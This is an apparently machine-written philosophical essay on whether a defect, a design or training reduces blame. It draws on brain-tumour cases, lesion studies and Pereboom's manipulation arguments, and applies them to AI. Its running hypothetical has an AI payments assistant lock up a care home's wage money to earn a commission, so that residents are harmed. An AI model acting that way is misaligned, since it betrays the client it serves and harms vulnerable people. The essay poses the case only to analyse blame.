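# Whether a defect or a design should reduce blame for harmful behaviour, in humans and in AI systems

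## The argument from defects and the terms it uses

An agent is blameworthy for an act when it would be fitting to blame the agent for it. Causing harm is not enough to make someone blameworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* entry gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. That person caused the explosion but may well not be to blame for it. Cases are harder when the person knew what they were doing but acted on an urge or trait whose origin they had no control over. A man whose brain tumour gave him harmful urges (doctors have treated real patients like this) seems less to blame than a man with the same urges and no tumour.

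An AI system may do harm because of a bug, a fault that makes software depart from what its makers specified. It may also do harm because of its training, the process in which a model picks up its behaviour from data and rewards. The makers may or may not have wanted the tendencies that training produces. If the tumour lowers the man's blame, perhaps the bug or the training lowers the AI system's. But "you can't blame the AI" can mean that something excuses the AI, that the AI was never open to blame, or that its makers are to blame. None of these claims implies the others. For example, nobody blames a baby for pulling a lamp off a table, but this does not imply that the parents did anything wrong.

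### The payments case

Suppose an assistant handles payments for a small bookkeeping firm, and one of the firm's clients runs a care home. One Thursday the assistant moves £60,000 of the client's money into an investment that locks it up for a year, because the transfer earns the firm a commission. The client's records, which the assistant has open, show that the money is for Friday's wages. The home misses payroll, most of the staff leave, and eleven frail residents have to move out in January.

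The transfer reflected the assistant's standing disposition to make such transfers. The assistant gives great weight to commission and hardly any to what the client needs. This disposition is the same in all six versions of the case, but its source differs.

| Version | Where the readiness came from | Who wanted it |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk with a tumour | A growth in her brain, after twenty years of careful work | Nobody |
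| Clerk with a brutal upbringing | A childhood among adults who beat him and taught him to take what he could | Nobody |
| Designed clerk | People who chose his genes and arranged his schooling so that he would one day make this transfer | His designers |
| AI with a bug | A coding error that drops the client's needs from the score the system gives each payment | Nobody |
| AI trained to do it | Developers who rewarded the model for such transfers | Its developers |
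| AI trained into it by accident | Developers who rewarded the model for raising the firm's income, and got this tendency as well | Nobody |

The versions differ in more than their source. For instance, the clerk with the tumour used to have a different character, while the designed clerk never did. Such differences may determine the verdicts.

### The argument in premises

The case for going easier on the AI, by analogy with the clerk who has the tumour, runs like this:

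1. The harmful act came from a disposition of the agent.
2. That disposition came from a defect in the agent or from someone's design.
3. The agent did not control the defect or the design.
4. Lack of control over the source of a disposition reduces an agent's blame for the acts that come from it.
5. Premise 4 holds for AI systems as it does for people.

The argument concludes that an AI system is less to blame for harm that came from a bug or from its training. This assumes that the AI was open to blame to begin with, because blame can be reduced only if there is some to reduce, but no premise states that assumption.

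Experiments on language models bear mostly on premises 1 and 2. If a model does harm only under one odd wording of a request, it is doubtful that it has a disposition to do harm. For human patients, premise 2 is a contestable medical claim. A tumour and a change in behaviour can appear in the same year without one causing the other, or the tumour may have weakened a patient's control over an urge that was already there. Premise 2 also fits badly when an AI acquired its tendency by accident, because nothing in its training broke down and nobody designed the result.

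People don't choose their tumours or their childhoods, so Premise 3 looks safe. But a clerk who notices a strange new urge to take other people's money can see a doctor or ask to stop handling payments. If she does neither and then steals, she had some control over the theft, even though she had none over the cause of the urge.

Most of the philosophical dispute is over premise 4, which seems to prove too much. Nobody chose their genes or their parents. If lack of control over the source reduces blame, it also reduces the blame of the ordinary greedy clerk, who has no tumour and had a pleasant childhood. Philosophers use manipulation arguments to raise this problem. They compare an agent with secretly implanted motives to an ordinary or designed agent, and argue that both deserve the same verdict. One can accept the result and conclude that blame is appropriate much less often than people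 think. Or one can deny that the source matters in itself, and hold that the tumour reduces blame only where it damages something the clerk needs at the moment of acting, such as her ability to stop herself. Someone who holds the second view should replace premise 4 with the narrower premise that a source outside the agent's control reduces blame when it impairs the agent's control over the act. The narrower premise doesn't reduce the greedy clerk's blame. It also makes the AI versions harder to settle, because one then has to work out what the bug or the training impaired.

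Premise 5 faces two objections. The first is that AI systems may not be open to blame at all, in which case there is nothing to reduce. The second is that they may be open to blame, but being designed does not reduce it. Surveys of how ordinary people assign blame can show how many of them accept premises 4 and 5, but not whether the premises are true. The argument also does not address who should pay for the harm, which courts have to decide in real incidents even if they cannot blame the software.

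### Excuse, exemption and mitigation

The standard vocabulary for letting people off comes from *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), a lecture by the British philosopher P. F. Strawson. He began with how people feel when someone injures them, and looked at what makes those feelings go away. He observed that people's resentment depends largely on the attitude behind the act. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it in contempt, but I will not resent it in the same way. Later writers use the term "quality of will" for the good will, ill will or indifference towards others that a person's act expresses.

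Some pleas work by showing that the agent's will was fine after all. "He didn't know", "He was pushed" and "It was the only way" are Strawson's examples. A friend who misses your birthday dinner because her train broke down has a plea of this sort. It is an excuse, a fact about one act that removes blame from an agent who is otherwise open to blame, and it leaves her standing with you exactly as it was. You will expect her next year. An exemption is a fact about the agent herself, such as being an infant, and it puts her outside blame altogether. "He's only a child" is Strawson's plainest case. (The words "excuse" and "exemption" are not his. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits them to Gary Watson, an American philosopher who wrote about Strawson in 1987.)

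Strawson thought that people tend to drop resentment towards an exempt agent and take up what he called the objective attitude, seeing the agent as someone to manage, cure, train or perhaps just avoid. This fairly describes how engineers already treat a faulty program. The attitude need not be lenient in practice. An employer may take the clerk with the tumour off the payments desk at once, and keep her off it, without blaming her.

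Strawson also noticed a less clear-cut plea, "He wasn't himself", which people use of someone under great strain or acting on a hypnotist's suggestion. In these cases resentment disappears, or at least weakens. When it only weakens, that is mitigation, a reduction of blame that leaves some in place. If a colleague snaps at you in the week her father is dying, she has still been rude, but you hold it against her much less.

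None of the six versions of the payments case contains an ordinary excuse. Russell, summarising Strawson, says that where an excuse applies, the agent's quality of will is unobjectionable, which isn't true of the clerk with the tumour. No one pushed her, she had the payroll date on her screen, and she put a commission ahead of other people's wages. Any plea for her must be for exemption, perhaps only while the tumour lasts, or for mitigation. The clerk with the brutal upbringing is in a similar position. Strawson said that peculiarly unfortunate "formative circumstances" promote the objective attitude, but he added "at least to some extent", which allows for blame to be reduced rather than removed.

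Philosophers also disagree about the more basic question of what kind of fact blameworthiness is. On Watson's reading of Strawson, people are responsible because a practice of holding one another responsible exists, and there is no prior fact for the practice to get right or wrong. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza objected that this would put any group's practices beyond criticism. The objection has some force for machines, because a whole office resenting its software would hardly show that the software deserved it.

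### Senses of responsibility

A defect might remove one kind of blame but not another. This idea came from an exchange between Watson and Susan Wolf. Wolf argued in 1990 that a person may act from her own values and yet not be responsible for having them, because a traumatic childhood may have given them to her. Watson replied in 1996 by distinguishing two kinds of responsibility, attributability and accountability. As Levy summarises them in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, an agent is responsible in the first sense if her act expresses who she is and where she stands on questions of value, and in the second if it is fair to sanction her for it. David Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) added answerability as a third kind between the two.

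Attributability means that an act shows something about the agent's own character or will. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (Altehenger, Menges and Schulte, 2024) explains it with the example of two people who step on your foot. One does it because somebody pushed her, and the other because she wants to hurt you. Only the second person's act shows that she is cruel. You can judge her cruel and disapprove without being angry or believing that anyone should punish her.

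An agent is answerable when others can ask her for her reasons. Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, points out that "Why are you so short?" can at most be a request for an explanation, since no one can justify their height. "Why did you tell him what I earn?" can also be a request for justification. A person can owe such an answer without being at fault. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine the head of a research group who lets an AI agent run her correspondence, and the agent sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person. On their account, she has to explain and justify the instructions she gave it, and whether she is also blameworthy is a separate question. The example is about the human user's answerability and leaves open whether the AI agent is responsible in any sense.

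Accountability involves demands and consequences for failing to meet them. If your neighbour promised to feed your cat but went to the beach instead, you might be angry, expect an apology, and refuse to lend him your car again. Watson thought that because this kind of blame can leave the person worse off, it raises questions of fairness that a judgement of character does not.

Shoemaker developed the scheme in his 2015 book, *Responsibility from the Margins*. Talbert (2016) explains in a review of the book that disdain responds to a person's character, disapproval to her judgement, and anger to her regard for others. One of these responses can be appropriate without the others. Disdain may be appropriate towards a psychopath for his cruelty, but anger may not be, because anger in Shoemaker's sense demands that its target grasp what he has done to someone, which the psychopath cannot do. Talbert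 doubts that all anger makes this demand, since people stay angry with the dead, from whom they expect no acknowledgement.

Smith rejects this division and argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. If she is right, the argument from defects needs one verdict, but if Shoemaker is right it may need several, because premise 4 will be more plausible for some kinds of responsibility than for others. For attributability, premise 4 seems weak, since the clerk with the brutal upbringing is callous about other people's money, and the sad history behind his callousness does not make him less callous. Premise 4 is much stronger for accountability. Watson allowed that this kind of blame should perhaps be softer towards someone whose "squalid circumstances" had made it overwhelmingly difficult to develop respect for the standards in question.

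Basic desert is the most demanding of these notions. Someone who deserves blame in this sense deserves it for the act itself, apart from any good the blaming does. Suppose a man who took the credit for your work has retired abroad, will never have another colleague and will never speak to you again. If he still deserves your blame, though it would protect and improve nobody, he deserves it in the basic sense. The philosopher Derk Pereboom denies that anyone deserves blame in this way. He would keep some of the practice of blaming for purposes such as protecting possible victims, repairing relationships and helping people improve morally. If he is right, the clerk's tumour cannot lower her basic desert, because she had none to begin with, and the remaining question is which response to her would do some good.

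Philosophers are nowhere near agreement on any of this. Shoemaker (2020), in *Responsibility*, listed the types of theory then on offer from a to z and called the list partial. Rudy-Hiller, in *It's (almost) all about desert*, replied that the most basic division among them is over the role of deserved harm. That seems right for the payments case at least. Two people who disagree about the clerk with the tumour may agree on every fact about her and differ only on whether anyone deserves to suffer blame.

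### Control, knowledge and responsiveness to reasons

*Computing and Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2012) lists three conditions that most accounts of responsibility share. The agent must have caused the outcome and had some control over it, must have been able to know and consider the consequences, and must have acted freely. Philosophers often combine the first and third into a control condition and call the second the knowledge condition. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabelled the vial fails the knowledge condition, while a driver who has the first seizure of his life at the wheel fails the control condition.

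In the payments case, the wages are in the records the assistant has open, so the argument has to be about control, at least for the clerks. Whether an AI system knows what is in its records is part of the dispute over premise 5. Calling the AI autonomous does not help, because in computer science, as the encyclopedia's computing entry notes, the word tends to mean that a system does complex tasks without a human in the loop, which is different from acting on its own motives.

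One natural view is that control is the ability to do otherwise. Harry Frankfurt attacked this view in 1969 with a story about a man, Jones, who is deciding whether to do something. Black wants him to do it and will interfere with his thinking if he shows any sign of refusing. Jones does it on his own, and Black never interferes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Critics reply that the story works only if Black can tell in advance what Jones will do, and that this either assumes determinism from the start or leaves Jones an alternative.

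Fischer and Ravizza sided with Frankfurt, and in *Responsibility and Control* (1998) they built the most influential account of control on his view. They look at the process that actually produced the act, which they call the mechanism. An agent has guidance control over an act when the mechanism is the agent's own and is responsive to reasons. Jones has guidance control because his ordinary deliberation would have responded to a good reason to refuse, had there been one, and Black's readiness to intervene does not change that. A man acting under hypnosis lacks it, since he would do the same whatever reasons there were.

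*Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, an essay on psychopaths and punishment, divides responsiveness into two parts. The agent must be receptive to reasons, meaning she can recognise that something counts for or against an act. She must also be reactive to them, meaning she can govern what she does in light of them. A smoker who knows the risk of lung cancer but smokes anyway may be receptive without being reactive. Someone who cannot see what is wrong with reading his wife's letters fails to be receptive.

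Fischer and Ravizza require only moderate responsiveness to reasons. The agent may miss some good reasons, but those she does recognise must form an understandable pattern, and some must be moral. If she accepts one reason as enough to stop her, she must accept a stronger reason as enough too. A clerk who holds back when the client would lose £50 but goes ahead when the client would lose £60,000 does not have such a pattern.

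Fischer and Ravizza treat the requirement that the mechanism be the agent's own as a historical condition, so it matters how the agent came by the mechanism as well as how well it works now. Their account therefore tests the six assistants for both responsiveness and ownership. The clerk with the tumour may fail on responsiveness, if the tumour has damaged her ability to stop. The designed clerk may be as responsive as anyone, and if he escapes blame it will have to be because he fails on ownership. It is also hard to say what counts as the mechanism. What goes on in the clerk with the tumour may look responsive enough if it is described as "deliberation", but may not if it is described as "deliberation with a growth pressing on the frontal lobe". Some later writers apply the test to whole agents instead, partly because they were unhappy with the focus on mechanisms.

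Their test sets a threshold, but control also seems to come in degrees, and the idea that a defect reduces blame depends on this. Kaiserman (2020), in *Reasons-sensitivity and degrees of free will*, proposes that an act is free to the extent that the agent was sensitive, in acting, to reasons for or against it. In an invented example, two assistants face the same ten situations, in which they could earn a commission by moving a client's money but have a strong reason to refrain, such as wages or a tax bill falling due. One refrains in eight and the other in two. If those numbers reflect what each is able to do, the first has more control, and is more to blame if both make the transfer in an eleventh situation.

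Two assistants with the same score can have different faults. Suppose each refrains in two situations out of ten. The first recognises the reason to refrain in nine situations but manages to act on it in only two, so her problem is with reactivity. The second recognises the reason in only two situations and acts on it both times, so his problem is with receptivity.

A healthy thief might also refrain in two of the ten. He sees the reason every time and could act on it, but he prefers the money, so refraining rarely does not reduce his blame. Counting how often someone refrains therefore cannot distinguish weak control from bad will. To tell them apart, one has to change the reasons and see whether the behaviour changes. If an auditor sits at the next desk, the thief stops at once. If the clerk with the tumour carries on regardless, that is some evidence that she could not stop. If she stops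 too, the claim that she had no control is harder to defend, and her defenders must argue from where the urge came from instead.

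## Brain tumours and acquired changes in behaviour

Discussions of tumours and blame usually focus on two men. Charles Whitman killed his wife, his mother and more than a dozen other people in Texas in 1966, and a pathologist then found a tumour in his brain. A schoolteacher in Virginia made sexual advances to a child, and his behaviour returned to normal after surgeons removed a tumour. The medical evidence that a tumour caused the behaviour is much stronger for the schoolteacher, although Whitman is the more famous example.

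### Charles Whitman

Whitman was a 25-year-old student and former Marine. In the early hours of 1 August 1966 he killed his mother and his wife. Later that day he took several guns up the tower of the University of Texas and shot at people until police killed him. KFF Health News quotes a note he left on his wife's body, in which he complained of "many unusual and irrational thoughts". He also asked for an autopsy, because he was convinced it would show something physically wrong with his brain.

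The pathologist did find a tumour, but wrote that it had "no correlation with psychosis", according to SchoolShooters.info's *Charles Whitman's Autopsy Report*. Governor John Connally then appointed a committee of medical specialists. The Daily Texan's *Fifty years later brain tumor possible cause* (2016) reprints a news story from that September about their findings. The tumour was highly malignant, and Kenneth Earle, chief neuropathologist at the Armed Forces Institute of Pathology, said it would have killed Whitman within a year without treatment. The committee said the relationship between the tumour and the shootings "cannot be established with clarity", but that the tumour "conceivably could have contributed to his inability to control his emotions and actions".

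People who cite the case often repeat only that last remark. But the committee's pathologists also found no evidence of a clinical neurological abnormality, according to The Daily Texan's *Play deprivation seen as one of the factors* (2016). The committee made no formal psychiatric diagnosis, because nobody had examined Whitman recently enough. It did describe other troubles, including years of stress and isolation, hostility towards his father, and stimulant drugs he took to meet academic deadlines. Whitman's biographer, Gary Lavergne, wrote in 1997 that nearly all the physicians and criminologists who knew the case thought the tumour "innocent". Some neurologists still suspect that it pressed on the amygdala, a structure involved in fear and aggression.

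So premise 2 of the argument from defects, that the disposition came from a defect, is unproven for Whitman. Premise 3 is doubtful too. Nautilus' *How Should Society Judge a Defendant with a Brain Tumor?* (2017) describes Whitman's visit to a psychiatrist, Maurice Heatly, that March. Whitman told Heatly that he had been thinking about going up the tower with a deer rifle and shooting people. Heatly asked him to come back, but Whitman never did. He may have had no control over the tumour, but he had four months to get help with an idea he knew was dangerous.

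Whitman's planning makes a sudden loss of control unlikely, but he may still have been unable to stop, since a person can plan carefully around an urge he cannot get rid of. The tumour may instead have damaged his understanding. Scientific American's *How Responsible are Killers with Brain Damage?* takes his letters as a sign that he was losing the ability to understand good, bad and other people. But the letters are ambiguous. He wrote that he loved his wife and wanted to spare her embarrassment and pain, and he asked for some of his money to go to a mental health organisation.

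### The schoolteacher

Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow, neurologists at the University of Virginia, published the schoolteacher's case in 2003. At 40 he started to collect pornography, some of it involving children, and to visit prostitutes. He then made sexual advances to his young stepdaughter. A court convicted him and offered him a treatment programme as an alternative to prison, but the programme expelled him for propositioning staff and other patients. The night before his sentencing he went to hospital with a headache and said he was afraid he would rape his landlady.

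The doctors found an egg-sized tumour pressing on the right orbitofrontal cortex. This part of the frontal lobe lies just above the eyes and helps people weigh consequences and hold back impulses. After surgeons removed the tumour, the man completed a treatment programme and, some months later, went home to his family. In 2001 the headaches came back and he began secretly collecting pornography again. A scan showed the tumour had regrown. Surgeons removed it a second time, and the behaviour subsided again.

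The behaviour appeared and disappeared with the tumour twice, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. There is no comparable evidence for Whitman, because nobody knew about his tumour until after he died.

The schoolteacher knew that what he was doing was wrong. He hid it, and he told his doctors that his desire for pleasure overrode his restraint. In reasons-responsiveness terms, he was receptive to the reasons against his behaviour but reacted to them poorly. His expulsion is the best evidence of this. He badly wanted to stay out of prison, but he propositioned people in the one place where doing so would send him there. An ordinary offender with the same wish would probably have waited. But he took care to hide the pornography, so the risk of discovery still had some effect on him. This suggests that his control was weakened, which would reduce his blame but not remove it.

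An Italian paediatrician had a tumour that pressed on the same part of the brain as the schoolteacher's. At 64 he abused a girl in a kindergarten doctor's office and left the door wide open. When police arrested him, he seemed not to realise how serious his behaviour was, morally or legally, according to Atlas of Science's *Pedophilia emerging in a 64 years old pediatrician*. His defenders can therefore argue that he no longer understood what he was doing, whereas the schoolteacher's have to argue that he couldn't restrain himself.

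It is less clear that the schoolteacher's tumour created his desires. Burns told CBS News, in *Tumor Goes, So Does Bad Behavior*, that it might have "released some pre-existing urges". The man had been strongly interested in pornography since his teens, though he denied any earlier attraction to children. *Pedophilia and Temporal Lobe Disturbances*, a report on two older professional men with brain disease, raises the same possibility, that a general rise in sexual drive could unmask a predisposition. If so, the tumour explains the schoolteacher's loss of restraint but not his whole disposition. That would still support reducing his blame, because many people have urges they never act on, and the tumour would have removed what kept him from acting on his.

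### Studies of many patients

Doctors write up cases like the schoolteacher's because they are striking, so the cases give little idea of what usually happens. For *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior* (2018), Darby, Horn and colleagues searched the medical literature for people who had committed crimes and had a lesion (an area of damage) in one part of the brain. In 17 cases, the timing of the crimes relative to the lesion was clear. Fifteen of these people had no record of crime before the lesion, and the other two stopped offending after treatment. Twelve of the 17 had committed violent crimes. The lesions were in several places, and no single region was damaged in all 17 people.

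The researchers then looked for a network that the damaged places had in common. They traced each lesion from its published image onto a standard map of the brain. Using scans of 1,000 healthy people at rest, they found the other regions where activity normally rises or falls with activity at the lesion's location. All 17 locations had these connections to the lower orbitofrontal cortex and the front of the temporal lobes. As a group, they were also more strongly connected to regions that people use to make moral decisions than were lesions that cause other symptoms. Another 23 cases, in which the timing was uncertain, gave nearly the same result.

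These patients' lesions were connected to regions involved in judging the value of actions and in working out what other people think, but not to regions involved in cognitive control, which includes overriding impulses. This suggests damaged understanding or valuing more than a simple loss of control. But the researchers had no scans of the patients' brain activity and did not test their moral decisions, so this explanation is a hypothesis.

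More recent work again suggests a problem with self-control. In *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression*, Miller, Lu and colleagues (2026) used the same method on 61 patients who became aggressive or irritable after a lesion, 29 of whom were also in the earlier study. The lesions fell into two groups with different connections. Of the 30 patients with a reported crime, 25 were in the group whose connections resembled the network previously linked to crime, and Miller and colleagues suggest that these patients had trouble inhibiting themselves. However, the case descriptions did not show a clear difference in behaviour between the groups.

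In January 2026 Martijn van den Heuvel and his colleagues argued that the method gives nearly the same map for any condition, because every map is built from the same scans of healthy people. The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool* reports that they fed in imaginary lesions at random locations and got essentially the same network. According to Askham (2026), in *'Overdue' debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, the method's developers replied that researchers can deal with this by comparing the lesions with lesions that cause other symptoms. Darby and colleagues compared theirs with 63 such lesions, and Miller and colleagues with 716. These comparisons are better evidence than the finding that all 17 lesions shared a network, which the method might have produced anyway, but van den Heuvel doubts that they solve the problem.

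Most people with brain damage do not become criminals. Darby and colleagues cite studies that found violence or crime in about 9% of patients with traumatic brain injury, 14% of those with frontal lobe injury, and as many as 57% of those with frontotemporal dementia, a disease that destroys tissue in the frontal and temporal lobes. The 57% figure includes shoplifting and traffic violations. Adolphs, Gläscher and Tranel (2018) write in *Searching for the neural causes of criminal behavior* that only a small fraction of patients commit crimes, wherever the lesion is.

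The percentages show that such lesions do not make crime inevitable in general, but not that the patients who did offend could have resisted. Similarly, the fact that most smokers never get lung cancer is no evidence that those who do could have avoided it by trying harder. Two lesions in the same region may differ in size or do different damage, and two patients may have had different urges to begin with.

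In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study investigating brain lesions and criminal behaviour*, several outside scientists also gave reasons to doubt that the lesion was always the cause. Graeme Fairchild, a psychologist, pointed out that people who drive drunk or get into fights are more likely to injure their heads, so the recklessness may come before the injury. He therefore found tumours more convincing. Seena Fazel, a forensic psychiatrist, added that doctors tend to publish a case only when the lesion and the crime seem connected, which leaves out the patients who harmed nobody.

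### When a treatment is the cause

Some people develop harmful urges because of a medicine. Parkinson's disease reduces the brain's supply of dopamine, a chemical involved in movement and reward, and doctors often prescribe drugs called dopamine agonists, which imitate dopamine. In a 2010 study of 3,090 patients with Parkinson's, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues found that about 17% of those taking an agonist had a problem with gambling, shopping, sex or binge eating, compared with about 7% of those not taking one. The urges often fade when doctors reduce the dose or stop the drug.

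This comparison avoids a weakness of the lesion cases, because it includes patients who took the drug and did not develop the behaviour. It was not a randomised trial, so some of the difference may be due to which patients were given agonists. Still, together with the patients who recover after stopping the drug, it is good evidence that the drug contributes to the behaviour.

A patient on these drugs may also have more control over the cause than someone with a hidden tumour. Suppose a man starts taking an agonist and begins to gamble online. If nobody warned him, he may think his own tastes have changed. If his doctor told him to watch for new cravings, and he said nothing because he was enjoying himself, he is partly to blame for the gambling that followed, even if by the end he could hardly stop.

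Deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes that send current to part of the brain, can raise the same issue more starkly. In 2004 Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a Dutch patient with Parkinson's whose stimulation let him move but made him manic. When doctors turned it down, he was lucid but bedridden. They asked him while he was lucid which he preferred, and he chose the stimulation, along with a place in a psychiatric hospital. If he had harmed someone while manic, the cause would not have been wholly outside his control. But he had made a reasonable choice between two bad options and had accepted the hospital as a safeguard, so it would be harsh to blame him as if he had chosen the harm.

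In *It's not my fault, my brain implant made me do it*, Cabrera and Carter-Johnson (2018) imagine a driver, Ms Q, who has a sudden urge to swerve into a crowded bus stop at the moment her implant malfunctions. She also says that the bus stop was not there when she swerved. If she didn't see it, she has the ordinary excuse of not knowing, as she would if fog had hidden it. If she saw it and swerved anyway, her excuse is lack of control, which depends on whether she could have resisted the urge. The malfunction makes either excuse easier to believe, but it is not an excuse by itself.

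### Morse's objection

Stephen Morse, a professor of law and psychiatry at the University of Pennsylvania, has long argued that finding the cause of an act does not in itself excuse it. He calls the opposite belief the "fundamental psycholegal error". Every act has causes, so if a cause were enough to excuse an act, nobody would be to blame for anything.

Morse thinks that an abnormal cause does not by itself excuse behaviour either. Suppose a small growth gives a man unusually sharp hearing, and he uses it to listen to his neighbours and blackmail them. Without the growth he would not have learned their secrets, but he still seems fully to blame, because it did not impair his ability to see that blackmail is wrong or to refrain from it.

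A good reply on behalf of the schoolteacher accepts Morse's point and holds that a tumour matters when it damages a person's understanding or control. This is the narrower version of premise 4, with understanding added to control. The schoolteacher, unlike the blackmailer, can appeal to it. On this view the tumour is evidence for an excuse rather than the excuse itself. Anyone can claim that an urge was too strong, but the claim is more believable when a scan shows pressure on a region involved in restraint.

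Morse would probably be less ready to excuse the schoolteacher. He doubts that loss of control should be a separate excuse, and argued in 2002 that most of what people call uncontrollable urges are better understood as failures of rationality. It is hard to tell an urge that someone could not resist from one that he did not resist. But the schoolteacher understood the reasons against his behaviour, wanted to avoid prison and carried on anyway, so it seems forced to say that he only failed to understand. One could say instead that the craving kept him from giving those reasons their proper weight, which is a failure of rationality in a broader sense, but it is not obvious how much this differs from losing control.

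If impaired control is what reduces blame, the schoolteacher is no less to blame than a man who has the same urges, knowledge and difficulty in stopping, but no tumour. Yet most people feel that the schoolteacher has a better excuse. Either they assume that the other man could have stopped, or they think that the tumour matters for some other reason.

### Other explanations of the excuse

The tumour might matter because it made the schoolteacher unlike the person he used to be. His family knew him for years without seeing this behaviour, and they took him back once it had stopped. It is natural to say that the acts did not express who he really was, which is a claim about attributability.

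But a change in character is not enough to excuse someone. If a gentle man inherits a company and becomes ruthless within a year, his employees are right to blame him, even though he has changed a great deal. An excuse does not seem to require a change either. Seven of the 17 people in Darby and colleagues' main group had their lesion before the age of 18, and two in the second group had lesions from birth. Someone whose brain was damaged at birth has no earlier character to return to. If the damage left him as unable to restrain himself as the schoolteacher was, it would be unfair to blame him more because he had never behaved better.

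Sudden change may still matter indirectly, because it may affect how well a person can control an urge. A reader of the Oxford blog Practical Ethics suggested that someone with a recent tumour might have had no time to build up defences against a new urge, whereas a man who has had a bad temper for thirty years has had the chance to learn to leave the room. The same would apply to someone whose urge came on suddenly for any other reason.

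Another explanation is that the tumour is foreign to the person, so what it causes is not really his doing. But a tumour is a growth of a person's own cells, as noted in the blog post about a Californian politician charged with shoplifting whose lawyer blamed a brain tumour. One could answer that a growth is foreign if it is not part of the healthy brain. But frontotemporal dementia destroys healthy tissue without adding a growth, and it seems at least as good an excuse. Dopamine drugs do come from outside the body, yet a patient who could easily ignore the mild urge to gamble they cause has little excuse for gambling away his daughter's savings.

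Damaged control or understanding explains why blame is reduced in these cases better than the foreignness of the cause or a break with the person's past. The person's earlier character may still matter to whether an act reflects badly on them. But what they could understand and do at the time seems more important for the kind of blame that involves anger and sanctions.

### Brain evidence in court

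In most American states, the insanity defence follows some version of the M'Naghten rules, which English judges laid down in 1843. These excuse a defendant only if he did not know what he was doing or that it was wrong. People with frontal lobe damage usually do know, so the defence rarely works for them. It would not have helped the schoolteacher, who was convicted before anyone found his tumour. Some jurisdictions also excuse people who could not control their conduct, and that test fits his case better.

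An English court was more lenient in 1955. Charlson, a devoted father, had hit his ten-year-old son with a mallet and thrown him out of a window, apparently for no reason. A doctor testified that Charlson might have a brain tumour, which could cause outbursts of violence beyond his control. The judge told the jury to acquit if they thought he had acted without knowing what he was doing, and they acquitted him. Lord Denning criticised the decision in 1961 because he thought a disorder that had led to violence and might do so again should lead to an insanity verdict, so that the court could send the defendant to hospital. This concern for public safety does not imply that Charlson was to blame.

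Herbert Weinstein, a 65-year-old advertising executive in New York, was accused of strangling his wife and throwing her body from their twelfth-floor apartment. He had a large fluid-filled cyst pressing on his brain, and his lawyers tried to use a brain scan in his defence. *The brain's hidden agenda* recounts that the court would let them tell the jury about the cyst, but restricted what they could say about its link to such behaviour. Before the trial began, the prosecution accepted a guilty plea to manslaughter. The scan may have helped him get the lesser charge, but no jury decided whether the cyst reduced his blame.

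Lawyers also use brain evidence after a conviction to argue for a lighter sentence. Sentencing allows for mitigation, which an insanity verdict does not, but the argument often fails. In 2023 a federal jury sentenced Robert Bowers to death for murdering eleven people at a Pittsburgh synagogue, after hearing evidence about abnormalities in his brain. Filley (2026), in *Certain Brain Injuries May Be Linked to Violent Crime*, notes that neurological evidence is now widely used in murder trials, although it is often unclear how to interpret it. Dolan (2025), in *Brain injuries linked to criminal behavior*, describes a study that connected later crime with damage to the right uncinate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres between the frontal and temporal lobes. Such damage gives a defendant a reason to ask for further tests of his self-control, but does not by itself show that he could not have stopped.

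Better scans might eventually make this kind of defence available to everyone. Carl Erik Fisher, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, told Nautilus that when we think rigorously about the brain's role in behaviour, it is not clear that a man with a tumour is different from anyone else. An ordinary thief's decision also happened in his brain, and a future lawyer might be able to point to the synapses responsible. The Practical Ethics post concludes that it seems inconsistent to accept the excuse for a tumour and refuse it for a badly wired synapse.

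Excusing people with tumours but not other offenders would be inconsistent if the excuse were simply that something in the brain caused the act. If the excuse is damaged control or understanding, the size and visibility of the defect don't matter. A faulty synapse that left someone unable to stop would excuse him as much as a tumour would, while a scan of a thief who could have stopped but preferred the money would only show how his brain produced that preference. Neuroscience might show that many more offenders have impaired control than courts now suppose, in which case more of them would deserve leniency. To show that nobody is to blame, one would have to find a cause in every brain and also argue that people are not responsible for what they do with working control and understanding if they never chose the character behind it.

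## Thought experiments about designed and manipulated people

Derk Pereboom, who denies that anyone deserves blame in the basic sense, argues that working control and understanding are not enough to make a person responsible. He is opposing compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for what they do even if determinism is true. Determinism is the claim that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including every decision. Incompatibilists think nobody could be responsible if determinism were true.

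Many people still blame each other after hearing that all their decisions may have causes. Pereboom therefore starts with a man whose decision has a much more alarming cause, then removes the alarming features one at a time.

### Pereboom's four cases

In every case Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons, and something beyond his control guarantees that he will decide to do it.

1. Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain by radio. Just before he starts to think about what to do, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic. They know he will then decide to kill White, and without the button he would not have.
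2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason egoistically much of the time. They do nothing to him afterwards, but their programming ensures that he will kill White when the occasion comes.
3. Plum's family and community trained him rigorously to reason in this way.
4. Plum is an ordinary man in a deterministic world.

In the version Pereboom published in 2001, the scientists in the first case controlled Plum's brain from moment to moment. Critics objected that a man controlled this way is hardly an agent, which would explain why he escapes blame but show nothing about ordinary people. Pereboom later reduced the interference to one push of a button. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, he compares its effect to that of disappointing news or a disgusting smell, which can make people behave worse but leaves them able to act and decide.

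Pereboom designed the cases so that Plum passes the main tests compatibilists have proposed. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (Buckareff, 2025) lists these tests. Plum acts in character, since he is often egoistic anyway. He wants to be moved by the desire he acts on, which is Harry Frankfurt's test. He responds to reasons, because he would have spared White if his reasons had been different. He can also grasp moral reasons and often acts on them.

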